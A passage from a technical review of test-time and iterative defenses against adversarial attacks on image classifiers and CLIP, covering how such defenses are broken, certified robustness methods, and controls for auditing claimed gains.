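Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) use a contrastive loss, which is low when altered versions of the same image have similar features and different images have dissimilar ones. An auxiliary network computes these features from the static network's activity. They expect an attack to disturb this pattern of similarity, so their defense takes 40 PGD steps to restore it before the static network classifies the image.

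They reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, 64.64% under PGD with 50 steps and 63.83% under the CW attack. All three attacks were computed on the static network and transferred. AutoAttack is normally the strongest of the three, but it was the weakest here because it returned most images unaltered, as in the transfer test of SODEF.

Croce and colleagues attacked the full defense with BPDA, averaging gradients over 16 random runs. They measured 58.4% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the static network. When they fixed the random draws, accuracy fell to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for about two points.

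The contrastive loss compares each image with others, which the released code takes from the same batch. The attacker also perturbs those images, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Croce and colleagues therefore wrote a version that uses a separate set of comparison images hidden from the attacker. That version did not improve on the static network even under a transfer attack, so control over the whole batch doesn't explain the failure. The original gain of about four points seems to have depended on comparing attacked images with other attacked images.

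They also had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512 to fit the experiment on one graphics card, which may have weakened the defense. But transfer attacks on the smaller batches gave 67.0% under AutoAttack and 63.9% under a stronger attack, close to the reported figures.

### Defenses that adapt to a batch or a stream

Some defenses adapt the network's parameters to the test images. Dent, by Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), does this to make the network's predictions more confident. Because the network adapts to the attacked images before classifying them, its parameters are no longer the ones the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

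Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied these defenses, which they call transductive because the defender learns from the test images. Their attack repeatedly lets the defense adapt to the current attacked batch, saves the resulting network, and changes the batch to fool the networks saved so far. The attack broke earlier transductive defenses that had resisted AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues describe the study as complementary to their own, which mostly covers defenses that treat each image separately.

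Adapting to a batch also lets an attacker change one image's label by altering the other images. Suppose a network labels an image "cat" when one of its features is above the batch average. An image with a value of 5 is labeled "cat" if the average is 4. An attacker who can't change that image can still change its label by raising the values of the others until the average is 6.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) found that adaptation can make a network more fragile when the network keeps updating as unlabelled images arrive. This kind of adaptation was developed for changes in style or setting, not for attacks. On paintings from PACS, a dataset of pictures in four styles, a common method called Tent raised accuracy on clean images from 78.82% to 83.72%. When every image carried a perturbation, accuracy was 12.40% without adaptation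 and 4.98% with Tent. Adaptation also lowered accuracy under attack on photographs and sketches, but raised it on cartoons.

Koziak and Guo propose a wrapper for such methods called SAFER, which works as follows.

1. Make four randomly altered copies of each image, always including some blurring or another filter that removes fine detail.
2. Compute the network's features for the original and the copies, and measure how well each version agrees with the others across the batch.
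3. Drop the version that agrees least, and average the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree well.
4. Use the averaged prediction both as the answer and as the basis for the next update to the network.

In tests of SAFER, the attacker has no access to the deployed network or its updates. It trains a substitute on similar labelled data and computes the perturbations in advance, using 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. When every image was attacked, SAFER raised Tent's average accuracy on PACS from 27.83% to 79.83%. Most of this gain doesn't require SAFER's weighting, since compressing each image as a JPEG gave 75.82% and a plain average over the altered copies gave 76.78%.

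Koziak and Guo limit their claim to transferred attacks. In a further test on the paintings, switching from PGD to AutoAttack made almost no difference, but an EoT attack that differentiated through the random alterations broke the defense. They leave attacks that differentiate through the network's updates to future work, but an attacker who knows about the alterations can defeat SAFER without this harder step.

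### Counterattacks for CLIP

Much of the recent work on test-time defenses concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. It classifies an image by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP can handle new classes without further training, so a defense that also needs no training is attractive. Without a defense, 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 reduce CLIP's accuracy to about zero.

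Many of these defenses assume an attacker who knows CLIP but not the defense. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, justify this by noting that CLIP's weights are public, while companies usually run their defenses privately. But this test is again a transfer attack from the static model, and it depends on the method staying secret, even though Liu, Chen and colleagues have published their code.

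The test-time counterattack (TTC) of Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) counters an attack with a second perturbation, a small change to the image chosen to move its embedding as far as possible from its current position. TTC doesn't need a label because it aims only to move the embedding away from a position the attacker may have chosen. To avoid altering clean images, it first adds random noise and counterattacks only if the embedding moves unusually little.

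In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) found that TTC does well only against weak attacks. On pictures of everyday objects, it kept 78.8% accuracy under one PGD step at 1/255 but only 26.3% under 100 steps at 4/255. Under the stronger attack, its accuracy over ten datasets was 6.8%. Liu and colleagues measured 27.2% on the same ten datasets with the same CLIP model and attack limit, so the result also seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Neither test used an attack designed for TTC.

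Kim and Um's own defense, MAC, counterattacks both the image and a slightly altered copy, then averages CLIP's scores for the two. Each counterattack takes four steps and can change a colour value by up to 8/255. MAC multiplies it by a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^{−(d − 0.7)/0.01}),

where d measures how much the embedding moves when MAC alters the image again. The weight is close to an on-off switch. It is 0.12 at d = 0.68 and 0.88 at d = 0.72.

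When the attacker knew only CLIP, MAC kept 45.2% accuracy over the ten datasets, compared with 58.7% on clean images. Kim and Um then tested an attacker who knew the whole defense, and accuracy fell to 17.5%. At each of its 100 PGD steps, this attack ran all of MAC in the forward pass but replaced it with the identity function in the backward pass.

A better gradient might lower this further. MAC rotates the copy by up to 5 degrees, shifts it by up to 4% and slightly rescales it. The shift alone can be nine pixels on CLIP's usual 224 × 224 input. The attack's gradient approximates these changes with the identity, which leaves out the shift, so the gradient for one part of the object ends up on pixels that show another part. Rotation, shifting and scaling are all differentiable, so an attacker could backpropagate through them instead. Most of MAC's apparent robustness also comes from these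 geometric changes. Without them, accuracy under the attack on CLIP alone fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

The counterattack itself is probably a smaller obstacle. If its steps use only the sign of the gradient, as PGD normally does, a tiny change to the image usually leaves every sign the same. The counterattack then adds the same perturbation as before, so the identity is the correct derivative for this part of the defense.

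### When accuracy is higher under attack than without one

Liu and colleagues noticed that altering an attacked image tends to move its embedding in one consistent direction, while altering a clean image moves its embedding in scattered directions. Their defense, Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), makes 31 altered copies by cropping, compressing, blurring and adding noise. It keeps the 16 copies on which CLIP is most confident and computes their average displacement from the original embedding. If the copies moved in similar enough directions, DBD treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding by 2.5 times the average displacement. Otherwise it uses the ordinary average of the copies.

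Multiplying the average shift makes up for an incomplete repair. Suppose an attack moves an embedding 10 units away from the right class and the alterations move it back by 4 on average. Averaging alone leaves it 6 units away, while moving it 2.5 times as far returns it to where it started. In tests on 15 datasets, accuracy under attack was 34.8% with ordinary averaging and 92.1% with the multiplied shift.

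When the attack targeted CLIP alone at 4/255, DBD reached 93.8% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.8% on clean images. The attack must have helped DBD, so 93.8% can't be its worst-case accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, which means worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

The attack helps DBD because PGD uses the correct label to choose how to perturb the image. The perturbation therefore carries information about that label, which DBD exploits by reversing it. On everyday objects, DBD correctly classified 95.83% of the attacked images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack. The advantage disappeared when the attacker used CLIP's own predictions instead of the correct labels. On six datasets, DBD's accuracy under this attack was 66.8%, compared with 67.5% for CLIP on clean images.

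In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defense. The attack backpropagated through DBD, using the identity for the parts that have no useful derivative, and averaged the gradients over random runs. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 100 steps, it reduced accuracy on everyday objects from 99.4% to 1.29%. A ten-step attack at 1/255, on a different version of CLIP, left accuracy at 50.79%.

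Without the defense, CLIP still correctly classified 81.05% of the images from the stronger attack, so these perturbations exploit DBD rather than CLIP. The attacker only needs to make the altered copies drift toward a wrong class, and DBD then multiplies the drift by 2.5.

Liu and colleagues conclude that such attacks remain detectable because about 81% of these images still exceeded the threshold for consistent movement. But the attack was designed to cause a wrong answer, not to stay below the threshold. An attacker could add a loss term for staying below it, much as Tramèr and colleagues did to get past the detector in Deep Bayes.

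### Closed-loop prompting

In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume a stricter threat model for a third CLIP defense, CLBP. The attacker knows every component and can compute gradients through the whole loop. CLBP adds small trained networks to CLIP. One turns the embeddings of the class names into extra inputs for the image encoder. Another turns the image embedding into an adjustment to the text, which then goes back to the image side. CLBP does this for 32 randomly altered copies of the image and gives more weight to copies that agree. Unlike MAC and DBD, it trains on attacked images, so its robustness doesn't come from test-time computation alone.

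The main tests used gradients through the loop but may not have handled the random copies well. The table compares their results with those of separate tests that used EoT. The perturbation limit is 1/255 throughout. The "general" version was trained only on ImageNet, and the "adapted" version was trained on 16 labelled pictures per class from the dataset it was tested on.

| Version and dataset | PGD, main tests | PGD, one draw per step | PGD with EoT, four draws per step |
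|---|---|---|---|
| General, textures | 38.95% | 34.28% | 28.72% |
| General, everyday objects | 86.94% | 79.55% | 73.14% |
| Adapted, textures | 57.57% | 22.93% | 19.28% |
| Adapted, everyday objects | 92.01% | 68.64% | 60.37% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that CLBP's gain doesn't come from obfuscated gradients, because it stayed ahead of R-TPT, a defense that adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image. But both defenses could have obfuscated gradients, so CLBP also has to be judged by how much accuracy it lost. Under the adaptive attack, it lost about two thirds of its reported accuracy on textures and led R-TPT there by only two points. The attack also used only four random draws per step, while Lee and Kim used 20 for diffusion purifiers and Croce and colleagues used 200 for ADP.

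Repeating the ordinary attack from eight starting points instead of one reduced the adapted version's accuracy on textures from 57.6% to 37.8%, so a single run had missed many successful perturbations. The paper also reports 47.34% accuracy for this version on textures at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so if the networks are the same, its true accuracy there can't be higher than the 19.28% measured with EoT at 1/255.

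CLBP also comes with a stability theorem. It concerns the embedding z* at which the loop settles, and shows that a perturbation δ can move it by at most

L · ‖δ‖ / (1 − q),

where q measures how strongly one round of the loop passes on a change in the embedding, and L measures how strongly the image encoder responds to a change in the pixels. Liu and colleagues estimate q at about 0.0001. The loop therefore adds almost nothing to the perturbation's effect, but it doesn't reduce that effect either. The bound is practically L · ‖δ‖, and nothing in the theorem keeps L small.

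Their measurements separate the effect of the loop from that of the random copies. On textures at 4/255, under PGD without EoT, accuracy was 10.26% with one copy, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four, then stayed about level up to 32. Running the loop three times instead of once raised accuracy from 45.98% to 46.69% and nearly tripled the time per image. The random copies thus account for most of the measured robustness, and they also make a single gradient unreliable.

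## Can an iterative classifier's robustness be proved?

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated size can change the classifier's prediction for a given image. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's gradients, so masking them can't inflate a certificate the way it can inflate accuracy under attack.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier classifies correctly with a certificate for at least a stated radius. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too loose to certify it.

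### Proof by vote

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the winning class to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

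R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the boundary of f is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and the winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, the winning class keeps at least 61% of the votes under a perturbation of size 0.5, and at least 50% under one of size 0.64. The proof depends on f only through p, so it holds whatever f contains, including a loop or a rounding step.

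Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Researchers estimate it from thousands of noisy copies of the image and use a lower bound that typically holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same label, this bound is only 0.9993, so R can't exceed about 3.2σ. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticizes this method because it can still issue a false certificate and needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. It instead scales up static networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes.

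The guarantee covers g, not f, so it does not apply when f is run once on an image. It also covers only small ℓ∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, but an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 3/255. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so for the same radius the limit is less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

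### Denoising before the vote

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p low. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) therefore puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together form a single classifier f. A poor denoiser lowers p but doesn't invalidate the proof. The custom denoisers of 2020 did slightly worse than networks trained directly on noisy images.

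Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model instead. They matched its noise level to σ, ran it once on each noisy copy, and gave its estimate of the clean image to an ordinary classifier. This certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, without retraining. The best earlier methods had reached 57.0% and 44.6%. The advantage disappeared at larger radii, and at 3.0 the new method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier one.

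These figures come from more than one classifier, because each radius uses whichever of three noise levels worked best. The version that certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, so its radius can't exceed 0.8 and it certifies nothing at 1.0. The version with σ = 1 reaches a radius of 3.0 but classifies only 60.0% of clean images correctly.

Part of the improvement came from the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% with a large classifier trained on extra data and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds on diffusion denoisers, which it describes as highly effective.

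### One denoising step or many?

DiffPure runs the diffusion model through many steps, but Carlini and colleagues got better results from one. The full random process produced sharper images, but the classifier recognized them less often. Each reverse step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy information about the original, and the model then invents details to replace what is missing. According to *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a single step approximates the average of the images that the full process could generate. This average is blurry, but it doesn't depend on any one set of invented details.

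Iteration did help when the steps added no noise. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler with 18 steps, which runs the network 35 times per copy. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on denoised copies from 64.0% to 73.0% for the classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, and from 71.6% to 73.1% for the larger one. Getting more copies right generally means a larger p, but these are not certified accuracies. The larger classifier was already more accurate on one-step images, so the extra steps may mainly make the images look more like the smaller classifier's training data. Fine-tuning has a similar effect without extra computation at test time. With the 100,000 copies the researchers used on CIFAR-10, the 18-step sampler would need 3.5 million network runs to certify one image.

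The number of steps affects only the size of p. The theorem doesn't require iteration, and it would hold for any denoiser.

### Diffusion classifiers

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, prove a bound for the diffusion classifier itself, which picks the class whose label best helps a diffusion model reconstruct the image from noisy copies. Its scores are averages over Gaussian noise, and the proof assumes that the reconstructed colour values stay between 0 and 1. A small change to the image can then change these averages only slowly, however irregular the network is. Each class probability changes by at most L · ‖δ‖, where L depends mainly on the noise levels and their weights, not on what the network has learned. If the two most probable classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer can't change within

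R = (p₁ − p₂) / (2L).

With the paper's settings, 1/(2L) is 0.39, so p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1 give a radius of 0.27, and no image can have a radius above 0.39. The average radius was 0.156. The proof also needs exact averages over the noise, or statistical bounds on p₁ and p₂ when the classifier uses a limited number of samples.

This proof depends on repeated computation because the averaging limits the change, but it would also hold for any network with outputs in the same range as the diffusion model's. It doesn't cover the cleaning step that gave the Robust Diffusion Classifier most of its ℓ∞ robustness. It also guarantees much less robustness than the classifier appears to have under attack. Without cleaning, the diffusion classifier kept 76.95% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, which is too large for this proof to cover.

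To get larger radii, Chen and colleagues combined the classifier with randomized smoothing. The original diffusion classifier was designed for clean images, so they derived a version for noisy ones. It denoises the noisy copy once, adds more noise to the noisy copy at many levels, and picks the label whose reconstructions are closest to the first denoised image. The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. DensePure is an earlier method that also uses a diffusion model as a denoiser but runs it many more times than the one-step method.

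| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a denoiser | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| One denoising step | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| One denoising step, fine-tuned classifier | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

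The last row comes from 512 images, while the one-step results cover the whole test set. The diffusion classifier was at a disadvantage because it used no extra training data and only a tenth as many noisy copies. But with 10,000 copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, it needs about 100 million network runs per image. The extra repetition helped somewhat, since using 100 noise levels instead of 1,000 reduced certified accuracy from 82.2% to 80.7% at a radius of 0.25 and from 54.5% to 50.8% at 0.75.

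On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the method certified 38.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 30.7% for one-step denoising.

### How far a fixed point can move

For equilibrium networks, a proof can use the loop directly. For example, a network with one unit might settle where z = max(0, x − 0.5z). For positive x, the fixed point is x/1.5. If an attacker changes x by δ, the fixed point moves by some amount Δ. The simplest argument uses only the fact that each round halves any displacement of z, which gives |Δ| ≤ 0.5|Δ| + |δ|, so the fixed point moves by at most 2|δ|.

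That bound is three times too large because it ignores the minus sign, which makes the unit resist the change. Monotone equilibrium networks take this resistance into account. If a layer settles at z = max(0, Wz + Ux + b), they restrict W so that, for some m > 0 and every vector v,

v · (v − Wv) ≥ m‖v‖².

This guarantees a single fixed point, which moves by at most ‖U‖ · ‖δ‖ / m. In the example, m is 1.5 and the bound is exact. An image is then certified if this movement is too small to change the class the last layer predicts.

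The bound applies only to the settled state, so it would not cover the equilibrium network that stopped after eight rounds.

*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) builds a limit of this kind into training with almost no extra computation. *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) linked such limits to those used in static networks. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), the 2020 design certified 21% of images and the best design in the 2023 comparison certified 36%. Unlike certificates from smoothing, these have no statistical error and need no noisy copies of the image.

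### Interval bounds

ℓ∞ attacks call for a different method. Interval bound propagation gives every colour value a lower and an upper limit and works out limits for each layer in turn. In the one-unit network, if x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the lower limit l and upper limit u of z satisfy

l = 0.9 − 0.5u and u = 1.1 − 0.5l.

The solution is l = 0.467 and u = 0.867. This is wider than the true range of 0.6 to 0.733 because the method treats z as if it could have different values on the two sides of the equation.

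So the limits are themselves the fixed point of a second, larger network. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, designed a layer for which this fixed point always exists and is unique. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, instead scaled the weights so that the loop would still shrink differences if every weight were positive, which is a stricter condition than the network itself needs to settle.

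On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Li and colleagues certified 35.0% of images for their iterative network, which had 49.7% accuracy on clean images. For a seven-layer static network with the same number of weights, they certified 34.4%, and clean accuracy was 48.3%. On a small version of ImageNet at 1/255, they certified 17.8% for the iterative network and 17.6% for the static one. The loop helps with this kind of proof because the limits settle as the rounds continue, whereas in an ordinary network they grow rapidly with depth. But a shallow static network also avoids most of that growth, which may be why the gain is so small.

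In the best run, the network kept 37.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, less than three points above the certified 35.3%, so a tighter proof could have raised the certified accuracy only slightly. The network's robust accuracy is therefore low even allowing for looseness in the proof, at about half that of the best static model on RobustBench.

More precise methods can certify monotone networks that were not specially trained for certification. In *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021) replaced separate intervals with shapes that also record how units vary together. Their tool repeatedly passes the whole set of possible states through the solver until the new set fits inside an earlier one. They proved that this new set contains every possible fixed point and that further rounds can safely tighten it.

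The convolutional network correctly classified 55 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Of the 100, 32 withstood PGD at 2/255, and the tool certified 29, taking about 41 seconds per proof. On an MNIST network with 87 units and a perturbation limit of 0.05, 75 images withstood PGD. The tool certified 30 of them at 16 seconds per image, while plain intervals certified none. An earlier method, from *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021), certified 24 and took about ten minutes per image.

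### Reusing fixed points

Randomized smoothing also works on equilibrium networks without restricting their weights, but every noisy copy requires a new search for a fixed point. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, measured 12.89 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 88.33 seconds per ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. They saved time by starting each search from the fixed point of an earlier noisy copy, which is usually close to the new fixed point.

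This makes the votes depend on one another. If the solver barely moved, every later vote would repeat the first, and the count would overstate the evidence for p. Gao and colleagues therefore rerun a small sample of the copies from scratch and use the results to estimate the largest plausible share of the winning class's votes that are wrong. If that class has 9,500 votes out of 10,000 and up to 2% of them could be wrong, they count only 9,310. At σ = 0.5, ignoring sampling error, this lowers the radius from 0.82 to 0.74.

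Cutting the solver steps per copy from 30 to three reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image to 2.55 seconds, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 stayed at 45%. The best Lipschitz-bounded design reached only 36%, even at the smaller radius of 0.42, although smoothing allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

The number of steps mattered much more when every search started from zero. At the same radius, certified accuracy was 13% after one step, 32% after five and 45% after 30. But accuracy without perturbation also rose, from 28% to 67%, so stopping early mostly left the network unable to classify the images at all. The fully settled equilibrium network certified 45% at a radius of 0.5 and 23% at 1.0, compared with 41% and 23% for a static ResNet-110 with the same training and evaluation.

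## How can one tell whether the iterations cause the measured gain?

Few iterative defenses have a robustness certificate that is useful at the usual perturbation limits, so the evidence for them is mostly their accuracy under attack. But an iterative defense usually differs from its static counterpart in more than the loop. It may also have more weights, a different training loss or random draws, and it is often harder to attack. One has to rule out these other causes before crediting a gain to the iterations.

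### Controls for the other causes

Many of these defenses add a loop to a network that adversarial training has already made robust. The control is to attack that static network alone, on the same images and with the same perturbation limit. For example, the SODEF paper reports 71.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when SODEF is combined with a larger network. That network alone has 66.56% robust accuracy, and attacks by Croce and colleagues reduced the combination's accuracy to 64.20%.

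If the defense adds weights or computation, it should be compared with feedforward networks that match it in each, and one network can rarely match both. A loop that runs five times through ten layers has as many weights as a 10-layer network but the depth of a 50-layer one, so a fair test includes feedforward networks of both depths. Unmatched comparisons can be misleading. In Bunzel's figures for accuracy on clean ImageNet images, adversarially trained models averaged 17.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, but only 8.5 points below ordinary classifiers of the same design.

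A second network can give a defense extra data, because it may have learned from images that the classifier never saw. Seven of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues attacked rely on a second network. The static control should get the same data. If the second network is a diffusion model, it can generate training images for the control.

For a defense with random draws, the control is to fix the random seed for both the attack and the test. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack that still fails with the randomness fixed is probably not working. Once the attack works, the difference between results with fixed and fresh draws shows how much accuracy depends on the attacker not knowing the draws. Another useful control is a static network that averages over the same random alterations without a loop, since this averaging alone gave most of SAFER's gain.

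A new training loss can make the weights more robust whether or not the iterations run. One control is to train a static network with the same loss. A quicker one is to keep the defense's weights and switch off the iterations at test time.

The last alternative explanation for the gain is a weak attack. To check, a researcher can run the same weights for zero, one, two and more rounds, and compute a new attack through each version. Reusing perturbations from the first pass would only measure how well they transfer. If accuracy under attack at zero rounds is higher than that of the attacked network without its loop, the attack is faulty.

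The number of attack steps should stay the same throughout this sweep, even though each step takes longer with more rounds. With a fixed budget of 10,000 forward or backward passes, an attacker could take 5,000 PGD steps against a single pass but only 100 against a 50-round loop. Accuracy would then rise with the number of rounds because the attack had fewer steps. The sweep should also include a gradient-free attack. If accuracy rises only under the gradient attack, as it did when SODEF's integration time increased, gradient masking is the likely cause.

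### When feedback matters only during training

Switching off the iterations had a striking result in a study by Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*. They added lateral connections to VGG16, along with three feedback loops between neighbouring stages of the network. The first pass is an ordinary forward pass. On each later pass, three of the layers add a correction based on the previous pass:

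activity(t) = feedforward input(t) + correction(t − 1).

The correction combines the layer's own earlier activity with feedback from the stage above, and can be positive or negative. Yan and colleagues trained the network with four extra passes and then tested it with zero to four. With zero extra passes, it has the same structure and number of weights as VGG16.

| Test | VGG16 | Trained with feedback, tested without | Trained and tested with feedback |
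|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet pictures | 71.08% | 71.65% | 71.74% |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 12.98% | 17.97% | 18.20% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 42.54% | 47.25% | 47.92% |
| Partly hidden vehicles | 34.50% | 50.01% | 50.72% |

Without feedback at test time, the network kept 87% of its gain under the attack and 96% on noisy and partly hidden objects. Training with one extra pass worked almost as well as training with four, at 17.94% under the strongest noise. Yan and colleagues suggest that, with feedback during training, the forward connections learn to map corrupted image patches to the same internal representation as clean ones. In one layer they examined, more of the noisy patches did stay in their original cluster of activity.

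In a version with top-down feedback but no lateral connections, the gain does depend on running the loop. Under the strongest noise, its accuracy was 16.09% with feedback and 11.29% without, compared with 12.98% for VGG16. But the network was trained with feedback, so removing it may reduce accuracy below that of a network that never had feedback. The comparison therefore needs two baselines, the defense with its loop switched off and a network that never had a loop.

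The study is much better evidence about noise and occlusion than about adversarial robustness. It used FGSM, a weak attack that left the ordinary VGG16 with 42.54% accuracy, while iterative attacks usually bring ordinary networks close to zero. Yan and colleagues also don't state which network's gradients they used. They didn't compare against a VGG16 given the same additional training without feedback, so some of the gain could come from longer training. If the result holds under stronger attacks, a defender could drop the loop, classify images at the speed of a static network, and test the network with AutoAttack.

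### An order for the attacks

The steps below come from the recommendations at the end of Croce and colleagues' study of test-time defenses, except for the last, which comes from the earlier guide by Carlini and colleagues.

1. Compute perturbations on the static network and try them on the defense. Include those that failed to fool the static network, which AutoAttack leaves out by default. For HD, the default gave 69.2% accuracy and the full set of perturbations gave 65.9%. Try other source models too.
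2. Run a score-based attack such as Square Attack and a label-based one such as RayS on both the defense and the static network. The defense should come out ahead under both.
3. Attack the whole defense with gradients, using several loss functions and restarts. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
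4. If the gradients fail, use BPDA and try several replacements for the loop, including the identity and an average over the intermediate images.
5. If the defense is random, average the gradients over many draws, or fix the seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for this particular defense. It should be stronger than attacks that ignore the loop. To make sure that a new attack works at all, try it on a defense that others have already broken.
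7. Count an image as correct only if the defense classifies it correctly under every attack.

The last step gives the worst case per image. Let c(x, a) be 1 if the defense gets image x right under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The worst case per image is

average over x of [minimum over a of c(x, a)],

which is never higher than the accuracy under the best single attack. If two attacks each break 40 images out of 100 and 30 of these are the same, either attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 50%. For a random defense, the saved perturbations need a final test on fresh draws.

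HD shows how much the choice of source model can matter in the first step. Croce and colleagues added HD, which takes 20 optimization steps on each image, to three static networks. They computed perturbations on each static network and on a version of HD with only five steps.

| Static network alone | HD, transfer from the static network | HD, transfer from five-step HD | HD, worst case per image |
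|---|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

HD raises accuracy by 3 to 9 points when the perturbations are computed on the static network. Perturbations computed on the shortened loop remove almost all of this gain. Counting an image as correct only if it withstands both attacks lowers accuracy by at most another 0.6 points. Carlini and colleagues also find that the strongest single attack often comes close to this per-image worst case, but calculating the worst case requires no extra attacks.

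### What software can check

Some of these checks now run automatically. Since September 2021, AutoAttack has checked for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool that checks for gradient masking before running the main attacks. It uses three signals: a large average gradient, a gap of more than 15 points between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that changes a lot when slight noise is added to the image. It flags a classifier when at least two are present. The tool also runs attacks under several measures of perturbation size and reports the worst result. Talluri reports that it detects 92% of masked configurations, but the threshold for the gradient signal was chosen to reach that rate on 12 known cases, so this is not an independent test.

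The tool's signals also seem poorly suited to some loops. If a loop makes the classifier so confident that its gradient rounds to zero, the average gradient is small, not large, and slight noise probably won't change it. The only remaining signal would be the gap between white-box and black-box results, which isn't enough for the tool to flag the defense. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that an iterative defense has useful gradients.

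Language-model agents can also try to write the attack. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of simplified defenses but only 13% of defenses in their original research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the simplified defenses and 21% of those in their original code. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate how much an agent could now help with an audit.

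### An invented audit

Suppose a team adds a feedback loop to an adversarially trained network and tests both versions on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Static network under AutoAttack | 60% |
| Defense under AutoAttack | 68% |
| Defense under perturbations from the static network | 63% |
| Defense, worst case per image over all attacks | 58% |

The 60% is an upper bound on the static network's worst-case accuracy. It is probably fairly tight, because AutoAttack was designed for such networks.

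The 68% is only an upper bound on the defense's worst-case accuracy. It doesn't establish a gain of eight points, because the same attack may be much less effective against a loop.

The transfer attack lowers the upper bound to 63%. It must have broken at least 50 images that AutoAttack missed, without any information about the loop, so AutoAttack was working badly. The remaining three-point lead over the static network does not count as a gain, because almost any change to a network makes some transferred perturbations fail.

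Other attacks broke 50 of the 630 images that survived the transfer attack, so worst-case accuracy is even lower, at most 58%. The team has no evidence that the loop helps.

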